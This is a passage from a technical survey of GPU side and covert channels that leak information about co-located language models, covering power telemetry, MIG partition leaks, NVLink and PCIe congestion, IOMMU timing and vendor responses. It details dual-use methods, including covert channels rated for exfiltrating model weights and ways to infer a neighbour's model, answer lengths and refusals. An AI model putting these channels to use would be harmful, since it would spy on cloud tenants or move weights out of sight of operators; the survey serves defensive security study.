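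The attacker in this second experiment could add text to the victim's session and choose which other sessions shared its batch. Few services would allow a stranger to do either. But the experiment shows that the private text in a session can affect the whole card's power draw enough for an ordinary program to measure, even with a slow sensor.

In a separate access test, Fu and colleagues started a container without administrator rights, gave it only a small MIG instance with one compute slice and 10 GB of memory, and found that it could read the power draw of the entire A100. Energon's assumption that a MIG tenant can see the whole card's power was therefore correct on this machine, which is their most important result for other attacks. They took the traces for the age experiments from the host, so they did not complete the attack from inside such a container.

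### What blurs the signal

The power reading on a shared card is the total for all its tenants. Suppose a spy wants to detect a 10 W change in one victim's power while six other tenants each fluctuate independently by 20 W. Their combined fluctuation is √6 × 20, or about 49 W. To make the change five times as large as the remaining fluctuation, the spy has to average about 600 independent readings, which takes ten minutes at one a second. Averaging works for a model that runs unchanged all day but not for a single request.

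Batching causes a similar problem inside one tenant's service. Vellaisamy and colleagues describe the energy of a batch as

E = F + N × S,

where F is a fixed amount that includes prefill, N is the number of tokens in each answer and S is the energy of one decode step for the whole batch. For 16 requests to Llama-3.2-1B with 4,096-token prompts on an H200, the total was 1.19 kJ for 10-token answers and 5.93 kJ for 512-token answers. That gives S of about 9.4 J and F of about 1.1 kJ. An observer who knew the model, the batch size and the prompt length could calculate N from the energy.

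Without that knowledge, the same energy use could have many explanations. A batch of 16 requests with 512-token prompts and 10-token answers used only about 2.5 times as much energy as a single request. With 4,096-token prompts, it used almost 14 times as much. Real requests also differ in length and start at different times, whereas every request in these tests had the same shape. A busy server's energy use may therefore reveal how heavily people are using it, but not much about any one request.

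An external current probe can sample millions of times a second, which avoids the limits of the card's slow built-in sensor but requires physical access. The probe still measures only the total current drawn by everything on the card.

### Who can read the sensors now

Power readings have remained less restricted than the performance counters. Yang and colleagues read power without administrator rights in 2023, as did Chaudhuri and colleagues in 2025. Fu and colleagues tested access in 2026, but they used driver 560.35.03, which was released in 2024, so their test does not rule out a change in newer drivers.

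Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their attack to NVIDIA, which replied that operators should disable telemetry for MIG and for confidential computing. NVIDIA also said it was cautiously considering how much more telemetry it could safely expose. This leaves protection to operators, and Fu and colleagues' container shows that a MIG tenant may still have access to telemetry. CPU makers and operating system developers went further in a similar case. After the PLATYPUS attack recovered encryption keys from the power readings of Intel processors, Linux restricted access to those readings.

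Clouds give some customers these readings. Yang and colleagues tested rented A100s and H100s, and most of the GPU models in the training-detection study were on cloud machines. A customer who rents a whole GPU sees only the effects of their own work, which is harmless. The risk arises when a provider shows several tenants the same card-wide reading, and none of these studies tested that in a commercial cloud. A VM may hide the sensors, since, according to NVIDIA's manual, nvidia-smi shows "N/A" for information that an environment does not support.

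Chaudhuri and colleagues propose limiting the sensors to administrators and showing tenants only utilisation and memory use, with a warning if the card gets too hot. That would stop attacks that read power directly, but a program could still use timing to detect changes in clock speed. An administrator can remove this timing signal by locking the GPU's clock at a speed low enough that ordinary work never reaches the power or temperature limit, though this slows the GPU somewhat. The power readings remain as revealing as before unless the operator blocks those too.

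## Does splitting a GPU into hardware partitions stop the leaks?

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) stops most of the attacks described so far. But since 2023, researchers have found several shared parts that still carry signals between instances, and three of these parts let an attacker identify language models.

NVIDIA says that, with MIG, "one client cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients". Each instance has its own path through the memory system, including its own ports on the crossbar between the compute units and the L2 cache. This isolation applies to full GPU instances. An operator can divide a GPU instance further into compute instances, but according to NVIDIA's user guide, these share the instance's memory and engines, such as the video decoders. Clients in the same GPU instance are therefore much less isolated from each other.

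Gu and colleagues tested the cache partition on an H100. In one MIG instance, they filled every set of its L2 partition with their own data and used the Invalidate+Compare method to check whether the data stayed there. In another MIG instance, they ran programs that constantly read and wrote memory. These programs displaced none of the data, so Prime+Probe doesn't work across instances. However, when a program ends and its context disappears, the GPU flushes the whole L2 cache, including the parts that belong to other instances. A spy could notice this flush, but most programs cause only one. Gu and colleagues add that earlier attacks through the scheduler, memory queries and refresh management also relied on resources that MIG divides.

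### Address translation on Ampere GPUs

Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) found in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* that the A30 and A100 have three levels of TLBs, the caches of recent address translations that Jin and colleagues later attacked. Each pair of SMs shares a first-level TLB, each larger cluster shares a second-level TLB, and all SMs share the third level. MIG assigns whole clusters to instances, so it separates the first two levels but not the third.

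NVIDIA doesn't document the TLBs, so the researchers had to work out their layout. They made the GPU translate an address, then changed that translation in the page table, the full list in GPU memory, without clearing the TLBs. If the GPU still used the old translation, a TLB must still have held it. They also accessed other pages before checking which translation the GPU used, and so learned how many translations each level holds and which ones displace each other. The third level had the same size and layout whether MIG was on or off, and further tests confirmed that one instance could displace another's translations.

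They used this to build a covert channel between two ordinary users. A read takes less than 850 clock cycles if any TLB holds the translation, and more than 1,250 if none does. The third-level TLB has two halves, and the sender displaces the receiver's translations in one half to send a 0 and in the other to send a 1. The receiver times its own reads to see which half has become slow.

The channel carried 31 kilobits per second in laboratory tests, with about 0.2% of bits wrong. At that speed, a malicious program could send out the weights of GPT-Neo 1.3B in about eight days. The channel worked equally well on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rents MIG instances, where the researchers placed three of their own accounts on one A100. The speed fell to 25 kilobits per second when the sender's instance was also training a network, mainly because the two programs had to take turns. Training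 in the third account's instance had no effect.

That third account didn't disturb the channel because ordinary programs rarely use the last TLB level. With 2 MB pages, the second level covers 64 GB, and no instance in the study had more than 40 GB. So once a program has touched all its memory, the second level holds every translation it needs. This keeps the covert channel free of noise, but a spy can observe little except while the victim is starting up and loading its data.

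Zhang and colleagues therefore recorded the first 30 seconds of training. A spy program in one instance of an A30 probed the third level while a victim program in another instance trained ResNet-50. They repeated this 100 times with each of six machine-learning frameworks, including PyTorch, TensorFlow and MATLAB. A classifier identified the framework every time, even when the victim trained a different network or used different pictures.

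The attack identified the software, not the network, although Gu and colleagues later described it as a way to recognise networks. TensorFlow's pattern did change with the network and the data, so its start-up might also reveal the network. Zhang and colleagues left that question for later work.

They also built a defence for GPUs already in use. A guard program runs in a spare instance and monitors the third TLB level. Since ordinary programs rarely use that level, a burst of misses suggests an attack, and the guard then floods the TLB with its own translations. This disrupted the covert channel without slowing other tenants, but the operator can't rent out the guard's instance. Gu and colleagues report, citing NVIDIA, that Hopper GPUs mitigate the TLB channel.

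### Media engines, memory clocks and the PCIe link

In *Veiled Pathways* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues examined parts of the GPU outside the compute units and caches. They found five channels but showed only one, through the PCIe link, working across MIG instances.

| Shared part | Where they tested it | Speed of the covert channel | What it revealed about neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
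| Memory clock | MPS | 0.5 bits per second | Not tested |
| Video encoder | MPS | 0.5 bits per second | Not tested |
| Video decoder | MPS | 2 bits per second | Not tested |
| JPEG engine | MPS | 2 bits per second | Differences between four image networks in training |
| PCIe link | MIG | 6.8 kilobits per second | Which of 12 language models was running |

The memory clock channel works because even an empty kernel raises an idle RTX 3080's memory clock from 405 to 9,251 MHz, and another program can read that clock through NVML. All the card's memory shares this clock, so dividing the memory between users wouldn't hide the change. But the RTX 3080 doesn't support MIG, and Miao and colleagues describe this kind of clock scaling mainly as a feature of desktop cards.

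MIG should close the channel through the JPEG engine, because it gives each instance its own share of the media engines. The JPEG engine decompresses pictures and exists only on some data-centre GPUs. During training, it prepares a batch of pictures and then waits while the network processes them. A larger network takes longer over each batch, so the engine is busy for less of the time. On an A100, its utilisation was highest with AlexNet and fell from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 to ResNet-50. Utilisation rose whenever training paused to check the network's accuracy, because that step has no backward pass. The time between these peaks gives the length of each round of training. Miao and colleagues did not report how often a classifier could identify the network.

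MIG doesn't divide the PCIe link to the CPU. Miao and colleagues split an A100 into seven instances and timed copies from CPU memory to one of them. The copy time rose roughly in proportion to the number of instances copying data. A spy can therefore detect another tenant's transfers by timing its own. It can also read the link's traffic through NVML, which reports an average over 20 milliseconds.

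They used the NVML reading to identify language models running in another instance. The victim ran each model with weight offloading, which keeps some or all of the weights in CPU memory and copies them to the GPU when a layer needs them. Using 60 recordings of each model, a classifier was 93.75% accurate at identifying which of the 12 models was running.

Without offloading, there would have been very little to record, since a 1,000-token prompt takes up only a few kilobytes. All 12 models would have fitted in a 10 GB instance, so they would not have needed offloading. RoBERTa-large, one of the largest, has about 355 million weights, which fill 1.4 GB at four bytes each. The attack is more relevant to models that are too big for their instance, and to training, which keeps sending new data to the GPU. Other devices on the PCIe bus would also add noise.

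An operator could block the NVML reading, just as it could block the whole-card power reading that Fu and colleagues obtained from inside a MIG container, but a spy could still time its own copies. Giving each instance a fixed share of the link would stop both the NVML and timing methods, but on a GPU with seven instances, a tenant loading a large model would then get only a seventh of the bandwidth, even if the other six instances were idle.

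### Memory barriers on Hopper GPUs

A victim whose model fits in its instance is still exposed to Gu and colleagues' attack. The attack uses memory barriers, instructions that make earlier reads and writes finish before later ones begin.

Researchers discovered a channel between the partitions of an H100 with NVIDIA's profiler. In one partition, they profiled a kernel that only counted upwards and barely used memory. The profiler normally recorded about 2,000 requests to the L2 cache. When a program in another partition launched kernels in quick succession, the number rose to tens of thousands, and nearly all the extra requests were memory barriers. Ordinary reads and writes in the other partition had no such effect.

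Gu and colleagues suspected that each time a program launches a kernel, the driver issues a barrier that acts on the L2 partitions of all instances. To test this, they wrote a program that only issued barriers. It produced the same effect when the barriers applied to the whole GPU or system, but not when they applied only to one block of threads. Copying, clearing or freeing GPU memory also triggered barriers, as did creating or destroying a context.

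A spy normally can't use the profiler, so the attack relies on timing. Launching kernels in one instance slows ordinary reads in another by only about 0.6% on average, and random variation hides most of this. But NVIDIA GPUs have a read instruction with stricter ordering rules, whose timing is much steadier. Launching kernels in the other instance slows it by about 0.7%, or roughly 11 cycles out of 1,570. The spy can measure this difference by running thousands of these reads in parallel and averaging their times. MIG can therefore leak information through slowdowns too small for customers to notice.

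The signal shows when the victim launches kernels, but not how large they are. Launching kernels more often produced more barriers, but launching them with more threads did not. The spy therefore has to infer the size of each operation from the gap before the next launch.

This was enough to recognise the 20 language models in the test described earlier with an average F1 score of 94.28%, with 300 traces of each model. The score was similar for models that only generate text (94.58%) and for those that first encode an input, such as translation models (93.71%). The models were small, with at most about 3 billion weights.

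The same traces reveal the length of an answer, because launches come more often during decode than during prefill. Gu and colleagues ran GPT-Neo 1.3B with answers of 30 to 100 tokens and used the duration of decode to tell answer lengths apart to a single token in 97.4% of cases. Answers of about 31 tokens took around 1.8 seconds, or nearly 60 milliseconds per token, and the spy took a measurement every 0.2 milliseconds. A faster model would leave less time between neighbouring lengths. The spy could distinguish prompt lengths only in steps of about 15 tokens, with just over 90% accuracy, because the GPU processes all the prompt's tokens together.

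The channel also revealed some information about the victim's inputs. The number of objects in a picture affects how many kernels an object-detection network launches. In a test with 50 traffic-camera pictures, a classifier distinguished light from heavy traffic with an F1 score of 83%. For a small mixture-of-experts model, another classifier identified which of 20 known prompts of equal length the victim had entered, with a score of 99%. An attacker would seldom have such a short list of possible prompts.

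All the length measurements used a batch size of one. If a server processes several requests together, the answers end at different times, and the launches change slightly whenever one ends. The spy may see several lengths but can't tell which request each belongs to. Gu and colleagues argue that people mostly use MIG for light workloads, where one request at a time is common. That is plausible for a personal assistant, but an operator can also run a batching server such as vLLM inside a MIG instance.

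Other tenants add noise because the spy can't tell whose barrier it has detected. The covert channel's capacity fell from 1.57 to 0.97 kilobits per second when one other program launched 3,000 kernels a second, and to 0.77 with two such programs. A second language model could add more noise. GPT-Neo launches 19,000 kernels in a run of up to three seconds, or at least 6,000 a second, which is twice the highest rate tested for a single program. Gu and colleagues did not measure how such noise affects model identification or length estimates.

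### Why Hopper leaks more than Ampere here

Barriers cross instance boundaries on both generations. On the A30 and A100, however, kernel launches don't trigger them; only the memory operations and creating or destroying a context do.

In the GPT-Neo run, an H100 issues barriers for about 20,000 events, all but about 980 of them kernel launches. An A100 would issue barriers only for the other 980 or so, mostly memory copies, which reveal little about the sequence of layers. The side-channel attacks therefore don't work on Ampere GPUs like the A100, though they could against a program that constantly copies memory, for example because its data doesn't fit on the GPU. The covert channel does work on Ampere, because the sender can issue barriers on purpose.

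The H200, another Hopper GPU, behaved like the H100. Gu and colleagues got the same results with drivers released between August 2024 and July 2025. They tested without CC mode because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that supported it together with MIG.

They suggest two defences for customers. The first is to issue barriers at random times, which hides the real ones. A customer can rent a second instance to do this, or use the same instance as the model, which adds no rent but considerably slows the model's own memory accesses. The second is to merge the model's work into fewer, longer kernels, which leaves less to detect but takes a lot of engineering, especially where a program depends on NVIDIA's closed libraries.

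### Page migration on Grace Hopper

NVIDIA's GH200 combines a CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module, and the GPU can read the CPU's memory directly. If the GPU reads the same region often, the system moves the data into the GPU's own memory. *PAGE404* describes two channels that arise from this process, and both work across MIG instances.

The first uses the hardware counters that determine when data is moved. Each counter tracks a 2 MB region. After 256 reads, the driver moves the 64 KB page that the GPU read last. There are only 256 counters, in eight sets of 32, and all instances share them. A spy can read a page 254 times, wait, and then read it twice more. If the page moves, the spy's counter was still there. If it doesn't, another program needed a counter from the same set and the spy's count was lost.

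As a covert channel, this carried 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. As a side channel, it correctly identified which of ten small benchmark programs a victim was running about 94% of the time. But the counters track only the GPU's use of CPU memory, and the researchers had to modify the benchmarks to use CPU memory. A language model whose weights and KV cache are already in GPU memory would have little effect on the counters.

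The second channel needs no such change to the victim. When a page is due to move, the driver takes a moment to respond, and the spy can usually read the page another 20 to 30 times in the meantime. The delay is longer if the driver is busy with another tenant's page faults, memory allocations or kernel launches. The tenants' containers on a GH200 share a single driver, so the spy can follow another tenant's activity by measuring this delay.

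To test this on language models, the researchers used 100 traces of each of the 20 models on Gu and colleagues' list. The best of five classifiers reached an F1 score of 93.7%. The researchers also tested on another company's machine, which most of the studies so far did not do. A classifier trained on a GH200 at CloudLab, a research service, correctly identified 72% of traces from a GH200 at Lambda, a commercial cloud, where the driver and CUDA versions were different. Random guessing would get 5%.

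The 72% is probably a better guide to a real attack. However, the researchers rescaled the measurements separately for each machine, so an attacker would first have to collect some traces on the victim's machine. The two scores also come from different classifiers, so the gap between them doesn't show exactly how much changing machines reduced accuracy.

The second classifier used only the burst of driver activity while a model loads, so the spy would have to be present when the victim starts, as with the TLB attack.

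The spy also estimated how many tokens a model processed, with an average error of 4.6. This test used 20 prompts and one model, Gemma 3 1B. Three features of it make the result less general than it sounds:

- The prompts were only 8 to 18 tokens long, while the answers ranged from 9 to 128. The estimate therefore mostly reflects the length of the answer, and an error of 4.6 tokens is nearly half the whole range of prompt lengths.
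- The model produced only about three tokens a second, so 4.6 tokens correspond to about a second and a half. At 50 tokens a second, the same timing error would be about 75 tokens.
- The spy found the end of the answer from the driver activity when the victim's program shut down. A chatbot's server keeps running after each answer, so this signal would be missing.

The attack by Gu and colleagues is stronger in this respect, because it detects decode itself and doesn't need the program to end. But the driver channel also works on neighbours that aren't using the GPU. It identified, with up to 89% accuracy, which of 25 standard CPU benchmarks such a neighbour was running.

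### NVIDIA's replies

Zhang and colleagues reported the TLB flaw in October 2022. NVIDIA opened a ticket for its developers, and the researchers had heard nothing more when they published a year later. Miao and colleagues reported their findings in February 2024 and received only an acknowledgement.

Gu and colleagues reported the barrier channel to NVIDIA in June 2025, and NVIDIA asked them to keep it confidential until October. NVIDIA gave them no details of a fix for Hopper, but said that Blackwell GPUs have stronger MIG isolation, which makes the attack's signal weaker relative to the noise. That should help, but if the signal were half as strong, a spy watching a steady workload could compensate by averaging four times as many independent measurements. Gu and colleagues report no tests on Blackwell, so how well the new isolation works is still unclear. They also contacted AMD, whose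 MI300X can be divided in a similar way. AMD planned to advise customers to follow existing good practice against side channels.

NVIDIA did not consider the Grace Hopper channels a security issue, saying that the leaked information is coarse and that tenants who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, the connection between the chips. The researchers replied that their attack doesn't require the spy and victim to share that connection. The delay comes from the driver, which both use, and could also arise on systems with several GH200s.

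The researchers are right about NVLink, since they measured delays in software and found that they were longer than the transfer itself. NVIDIA's first reason is stronger, because the attack recovered a model's name and an approximate length, not text or weights. The conference's reviewers also wrote that recovering a model's input or output would have made the paper stronger. But NVIDIA promises in MIG's documentation that one customer can't affect another's work, and it makes no exception for coarse information. A customer who considers the choice of model confidential would still have reason to object.

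Dividing the counters between instances would close the first Grace Hopper channel, but it requires new hardware. Closing the second would require a separate driver for each tenant, which NVIDIA's vGPU software provides on other systems but not on Arm-based ones such as the GH200. Even where vGPU is available, one manager program on the host handles requests from all the tenants' drivers, so the delays might move to that program. Another attack, *MIGraine*, shows that page faults leak information between MIG instances even when each belongs to a separate vGPU.

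## Can a tenant on another GPU in the same server observe a model?

A customer who rents a whole GPU doesn't share it with other customers, which removes most of the channels described so far. But the GPUs in one server still share other hardware, which researchers have used to recognise networks during training and to rank a language model's answers by length. These attacks usually work only if the victim spreads its network over several GPUs or keeps part of it in the server's main memory.

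### What separate GPUs still share

A CPU has a limited number of PCIe lanes, so in many servers several devices share one link to it through a switch. Some servers also connect the GPUs directly with NVLink, which lets a program on one GPU read the memory of another. GPUs attached to the same CPU usually share the memory controller through which they exchange data with main memory.

Tenants in containers also share the NVIDIA driver, so the delays described in *PAGE404* could appear between separate GPUs too. However, the paper's GPU experiments compared only instances of a single GPU.

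### Probing another GPU's cache

A GPU's L2 cache holds data from that GPU's own memory, even if the program reading the data runs on a different GPU. *Spy in the GPU-box* used this on a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight P100 GPUs. The spy ran on one GPU but placed its data in the memory of the victim's GPU and read it over NVLink. The spy's data and the victim's data then shared an L2 cache, so the spy could use Prime+Probe. A read took about 630 clock cycles if the spy's data was still cached and about 950 if the victim had displaced it.

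The spy has no context on the victim's GPU, so it can measure while the victim runs instead of waiting for a time slice. When used as a covert channel, the cache carried 3.95 MB per second with 1.3% of bits wrong. Two cooperating programs could send the weights of GPT-Neo 1.3B in about 11 minutes at that rate.

The researchers trained small networks with one hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits while the spy monitored half of the 2,048 cache sets. On average, it recorded 5,653 misses with 64 neurons in the hidden layer, 6,846 with 128, 8,744 with 256 and 10,197 with 512. The traces also showed how many passes the training made through its data. Between 256 and 512 neurons, each extra neuron added only about six misses, so a spy could probably estimate the layer's width only roughly.

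These networks were small enough to fit in the P100's 4 MB cache. With 784 pixels per image and ten possible digits, the largest has about 406,000 weights, or 1.6 MB at four bytes each. A large language model would displace the spy's data throughout the cache, as it would if both ran on a single GPU. The machine was also otherwise idle.

The attack needs permission to allocate memory on the victim's GPU, which users of a shared research server may have. A provider can prevent the attack by making only one GPU visible to each container or VM.

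### Measuring traffic on NVLink

Training a network on several GPUs involves sending a lot of data between them. Usually, each GPU has a copy of the network and processes part of each batch, and the GPUs then combine the weight changes they have calculated. At four bytes per weight, these changes take up about 550 MB per step for VGG16, which has 138 million weights, and about 47 MB for ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million.

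*Beyond the Bridge* (2024) introduced attacks that detect such traffic from congestion on NVLink. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) examined the link in more detail and found two ways to observe it.

One way a tenant on another GPU could observe a model is by reading NVIDIA's performance counters. Some NVLink counters cover only the program that reads them, but those with "total" in their names cover every program's traffic on the link. These show how much data moved, when, and in which direction. Ordinary users can read them only if the operator hasn't restricted the counters to administrators.

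The other is timing. The spy repeatedly copies 256 bytes, the most that fits in one NVLink packet, and measures how long each copy takes. Even a 4-byte transfer by another program slowed the copy by more than 10%.

Zhang and colleagues tested both on a DGX-1 and on a Google Cloud machine with eight V100 GPUs. The victim programs were eight molecular simulations and ten neural networks being trained, from a simple regression model to ResNet-50. The table gives the F1 score of the best classifier in each case. Random guessing would score about 6%.

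| GPUs the victim used | DGX-1, timing only | DGX-1, timing and counters | Google Cloud, timing only | Google Cloud, timing and counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.69% | 92.22% | 96.77% | 97.78% |
| 4 | 88.04% | 95.43% | 89.17% | 88.60% |
| 8 | 82.27% | 90.91% | 73.41% | 85.40% |

Each test used 180 traces, so one trace changes the score by roughly half a percentage point. The slight drop with counters for four GPUs on Google Cloud therefore isn't meaningful. The timing-only columns are the better guide to servers with restricted counters. The scores combine the simulations with the networks, and the attack didn't recover the networks' layers.

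The spy in the timing attack copied data between GPUs that the victim was also using, so this attack needs the same broad access to the machine as the cache attack. Separate VMs remove this access and therefore the timing signal.

In one experiment, the counters still leaked information between VMs. Zhang and colleagues rented a Google Cloud machine with four V100s and created two VMs on it, each with two GPUs. The victim's GPUs exchanged data with each other while the spy read the counters on one of its own GPUs. The spy's readings followed the victim's traffic even though the NVLink connection between the two pairs of GPUs was unused. Using these readings, a classifier identified which of 50 characters the victim was drawing in Blender, with an F1 score of 88.57%.

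Zhang and colleagues built both VMs inside a machine they had rented, so the test doesn't show that Google places two customers this way. The spy also has to install an older driver in its VM to access the counters. No one has repeated the test with a neural network as the victim.

Limiting how often programs can read the counters only partly helps. At one reading per second, a classifier still identified the Blender characters with an F1 score above 40%, compared with 2% for guessing. Blocking the counters entirely does not stop the timing attack. Some GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic in CC mode, which hides its contents but not necessarily its volume.

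The biggest gap is in the hardware tested. Both machines connect pairs of GPUs directly, but many servers since the A100 route the traffic through a chip called NVSwitch, which Zhang and colleagues left for later work. They also didn't test a language model split across GPUs. The GPUs running such a model exchange data throughout each answer, so it might reveal more than training does.

### Congestion on PCIe

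When a GPU saturates a PCIe link, other devices on the link have to wait. Tan, Wan and colleagues, in *Invisible Probe*, measured this wait from a different computer. In their server, the victim's GPU shared a PCIe switch with a network card that supports remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets another machine read parts of the server's memory without involving its CPU. The attacker read the same four bytes repeatedly. The interval between reads was about 1.3 microseconds when the link was otherwise idle and 9.6 when the GPU was exchanging a large array with the CPU.

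The victim trained one of ten known models, and a classifier identified it correctly in every test. The models ranged from logistic regression to Inception-v3, so some were easy to tell apart. Tan and colleagues also tried to recover the layers but failed. They compared a model containing a convolution, an activation and a pooling layer with models containing only some of these. The layers' transfers overlapped, so the combined trace wasn't just the separate traces joined together.

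*LockedDown*, by Side, Yao and Zhang, questions how often this arrangement occurs, since a GPU usually has its own PCIe lanes. That is true of most desktop computers but less convincing for large servers. Tan and colleagues cite a server whose eight GPUs would need 128 lanes at full width, and a CPU for it that provides 48, so even two of those CPUs wouldn't have enough. However, they found no public cloud where they could rent the combination of VMs and RDMA that their GPU attacks require.

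Side and colleagues instead studied tenants who share one GPU through vGPU and so also share its link. Their covert channel between VMs reached 90 kilobits per second, and they identified websites with up to 95.2% accuracy. They didn't try to identify a neural network.

Their measurements help explain why PCIe attacks become less effective once a model is in GPU memory. On one GPU, another tenant's 4 KB transfers barely changed the spy's timings, while transfers above 16 KB stood out. Tan and colleagues trained on batches of 64 images of handwritten digits, which take about 200 KB per batch at four bytes per pixel. A language model's prompts and answers usually take a few kilobytes, so they would cause almost no congestion once the model had loaded.

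The traffic returns when a model doesn't fit in GPU memory. *PAGE404* notes that the KV cache can outgrow that memory as texts and batches grow. Operators may then keep some of the data in main memory, where weights can also stay.

### Timing reads of main memory

The cross-GPU channel that Song and colleagues described in November 2026 targets such models. It works without NVLink or a shared PCIe switch, and the spy accesses nothing on the victim's GPU.

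The spy allocates a buffer in main memory and has one thread on its own GPU read it. Each read returns the address of the next one, so the reads can't overlap, and the spy measures the average time per read. On an idle machine, a read takes about 850 nanoseconds. It takes longer when another GPU keeps the same memory controller busy.

How much longer depends mainly on the victim's footprint, meaning the number of different memory pages it touches. In one test, a victim on a second GPU wrote 4 GB per second to main memory. When it kept rewriting a small region, the spy's read time stayed near normal. When it spread the same traffic over a large region, each read took about 80 nanoseconds longer. The delay grew with the size of the region and levelled off past about 24 MiB, which is 6,144 pages if each page has 4 KiB. Song and colleagues summarise this as

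delay ≈ k × bandwidth × f(footprint),

where k is a constant and f rises from near zero and then flattens. More bandwidth increases the delay only if the footprint is large enough. The shape varies between machines, and on a rented server the delay peaked within a certain range of sizes instead of levelling off.

### Locating the cause

Song and colleagues attribute the delay to the input/output memory management unit (IOMMU), which translates the addresses a device uses into physical addresses and blocks the device from memory it isn't allowed to access. The IOMMU keeps recent translations in a small cache. If a translation isn't in the cache, the IOMMU looks it up in tables in main memory, a process called a page-table walk. A victim that touches many pages causes many walks, and each adds work for the memory controller.

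The two GPUs in the workstation had separate IOMMU units, so the spy and the victim didn't share a translation cache. Further tests narrowed down the cause.

| Condition | Change in the spy's read time |
|---|---|
| Large footprint, IOMMU on | +70 to +79 ns |
| Large footprint, IOMMU off | −0.5 ns |
| Victim writes to 256 MiB of main memory | +80 ns |
| Victim reads from 256 MiB of main memory | Less than 1 ns |
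| A CPU program uses more data than the CPU's cache holds | Up to +210 ns |
| Victim uses the same memory controller as the spy | +336 ns |
| Victim uses the other CPU's memory controller | +0.3 ns |

The last two rows come from a server with two CPUs and are strong evidence that the delay arises at the memory controller. Swapping the positions of spy and victim gave the same pattern.

The evidence for page-table walks is weaker. The researchers never observed the walks. Turning the IOMMU off removed the delay and turning it back on restored it, but switching the IOMMU off may also change other parts of the data path, and the researchers could run this test only on their own workstation. Walks alone also don't explain why only writes slow the spy, because the IOMMU has to translate addresses for reads too.

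The channel worked between containers and between ordinary user accounts. The tests didn't include separate VMs. It is slow as a covert channel. Two programs exchanged 512 bits without an error at 20 bits per second. That is fast enough to send an encryption key, but sending GPT-Neo's weights would take over 30 years.

### Recovering answer lengths and refusals

The victims were language models that offloaded some of their weights to main memory. On the workstation, about 8 GB per second flowed to the GPU and 1 GB per second came back. Only the returning data slows the spy's reads, and it added just 6 nanoseconds to each one. That was enough to detect when a small model was generating text, but not to estimate how much.

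The effect was larger on the server with two CPUs, where a detector marked the start of an answer when the spy's reads slowed down and the end when they returned to normal. The attacker learned how an answer's duration relates to its length from one run of the victim's program, then used this to estimate lengths in a new run. With answers of fixed lengths, the rank correlation between estimated and true length was 0.99. For five models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, it ranged from 0.95 to 0.998.

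A rank correlation measures how well the attacker orders the answers by length, not how many tokens each estimate is off by. Offloading also makes the task easier because it slows the model down. One victim produced about three tokens per second, so an answer that was ten tokens longer took more than three seconds longer to generate. When the model's own output determined where each answer ended, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. On most models, the method was no better at sorting answers into short, medium and long than a simple measure of how busy the GPU was.

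The same durations can reveal whether the model refused a request if its refusals are shorter than its answers. Song and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on refusals and the accuracy on answers. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

| Victim | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.955 on 44 prompts |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs; a third run failed |
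| Llama-3.1-8B | Chance level in one run; two others failed |
| Mistral-7B | No signal, because it answered most prompts at full length |

The best score, about two mistakes in 44 prompts, comes from a single run of a very small model. Results are much less consistent for the 14-billion-weight model, which is closer to what a company might deploy.

### When the channel fails

The high correlations all depend on the detector having separated the requests correctly. It did this in six of nine new runs across the three larger models. In the other three, it merged several answers or split one into many pieces, usually because the spy's normal read time had drifted. Requests also had to be about two seconds apart. Answers ran together when the gap was a second or less, and the detector couldn't handle two answers at once.

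The memory system must also be under load for the victim's small effect to show. The spy can create this load itself, but someone monitoring the server could notice it.

The most important negative result is for vLLM with LMCache, which moves parts of the KV cache to main memory. Song and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight model in four configurations, including a continuous batch of 48 requests. In all four, the spy did no better than chance at telling whether the model was active, although writes to main memory peaked at 8.47 GB per second.

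They suspect that the writes were too brief, since LMCache sends data in bursts of about 16 milliseconds. A test with artificial traffic gave some support for this: a continuous stream of 50 GB per second was detectable, but bursts at the same peak rate, active 16% of the time, were not. The bursts also carried much less data overall, so their low average rate could be the reason instead. In another test with artificial traffic, nothing leaked below an average of about 2 GB per second. This threshold probably depends on the machine, because the workstation spy detected a model that wrote less than 1 GB per second.

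A server that offloads only its KV cache therefore seems fairly safe from this attack, and a model that stays entirely in GPU memory should be even safer. A model that constantly moves weights is more exposed, but slow and a poor choice for a busy service.

### Two defences

Disabling the IOMMU would remove the signal on the workstation, but it would also remove the protection that stops one tenant's GPU from accessing another's memory. Song and colleagues tested two other defences.

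An operator can place tenants on different memory controllers, which cut the delay from 336 to 0.3 nanoseconds. But in a server with two CPUs and one memory region per CPU, this separates tenants into only two groups. If eight customers rent one GPU each, most will still share a controller with another customer.

A victim can also pad its memory use so that its footprint looks constant. In a test with artificial traffic, an attacker distinguished a small footprint from a large one with a balanced accuracy of 0.96 without padding. After retraining on the padded signal, the attacker scored 0.70 with 64 MiB of padding and 0.47 with 256 MiB. Song and colleagues didn't measure how much padding would slow a real service, or test it against the attacks that infer answer lengths and refusals from how long the victim writes to memory. To hide that duration, the victim would have to keep writing after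 each answer ended.

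## Can these channels reveal prompts, answers or weights?

Researchers have inferred private details in prompts and reconstructed most of the words in some answers through GPU side channels. They did so mainly with models that run different parts of the network for different text, and usually with very good access to the victim. No one seems to have published a case of recovering a network's weights through a GPU side channel that software can observe.

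### How a text changes the GPU's work

An ordinary (dense) layer performs the same operations whatever numbers it receives. Multiplying 1,000 token vectors of width 4,096 by a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix takes about 34 billion operations, regardless of the text. The numbers slightly affect which transistors switch, and therefore how much power the card draws, but the card's own sensors are far too slow to link a change in power to a single number.

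These channels can reveal something about a text when it changes which kernels run, or how often. The simplest example is the length of the answer, which Song and colleagues also used to detect refusals by some models. The answer ends when the model produces a special end token, so two prompts of equal length can keep the GPU busy for very different times. Agents are language models that can use software tools. When an agent runs a web search, its GPU work stops until the results arrive, and the results then need their own prefill. An observer could probably tell such a request from a plain question.

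Mixture-of-experts models reveal more because the router chooses experts based on the token and the text before it. Two prompts of the same length can therefore activate different experts.

### MoEcho: reading text from expert choices

*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of experts reveals. Its main target, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, has 26 expert layers, each of which sends every token to six of its 64 experts.

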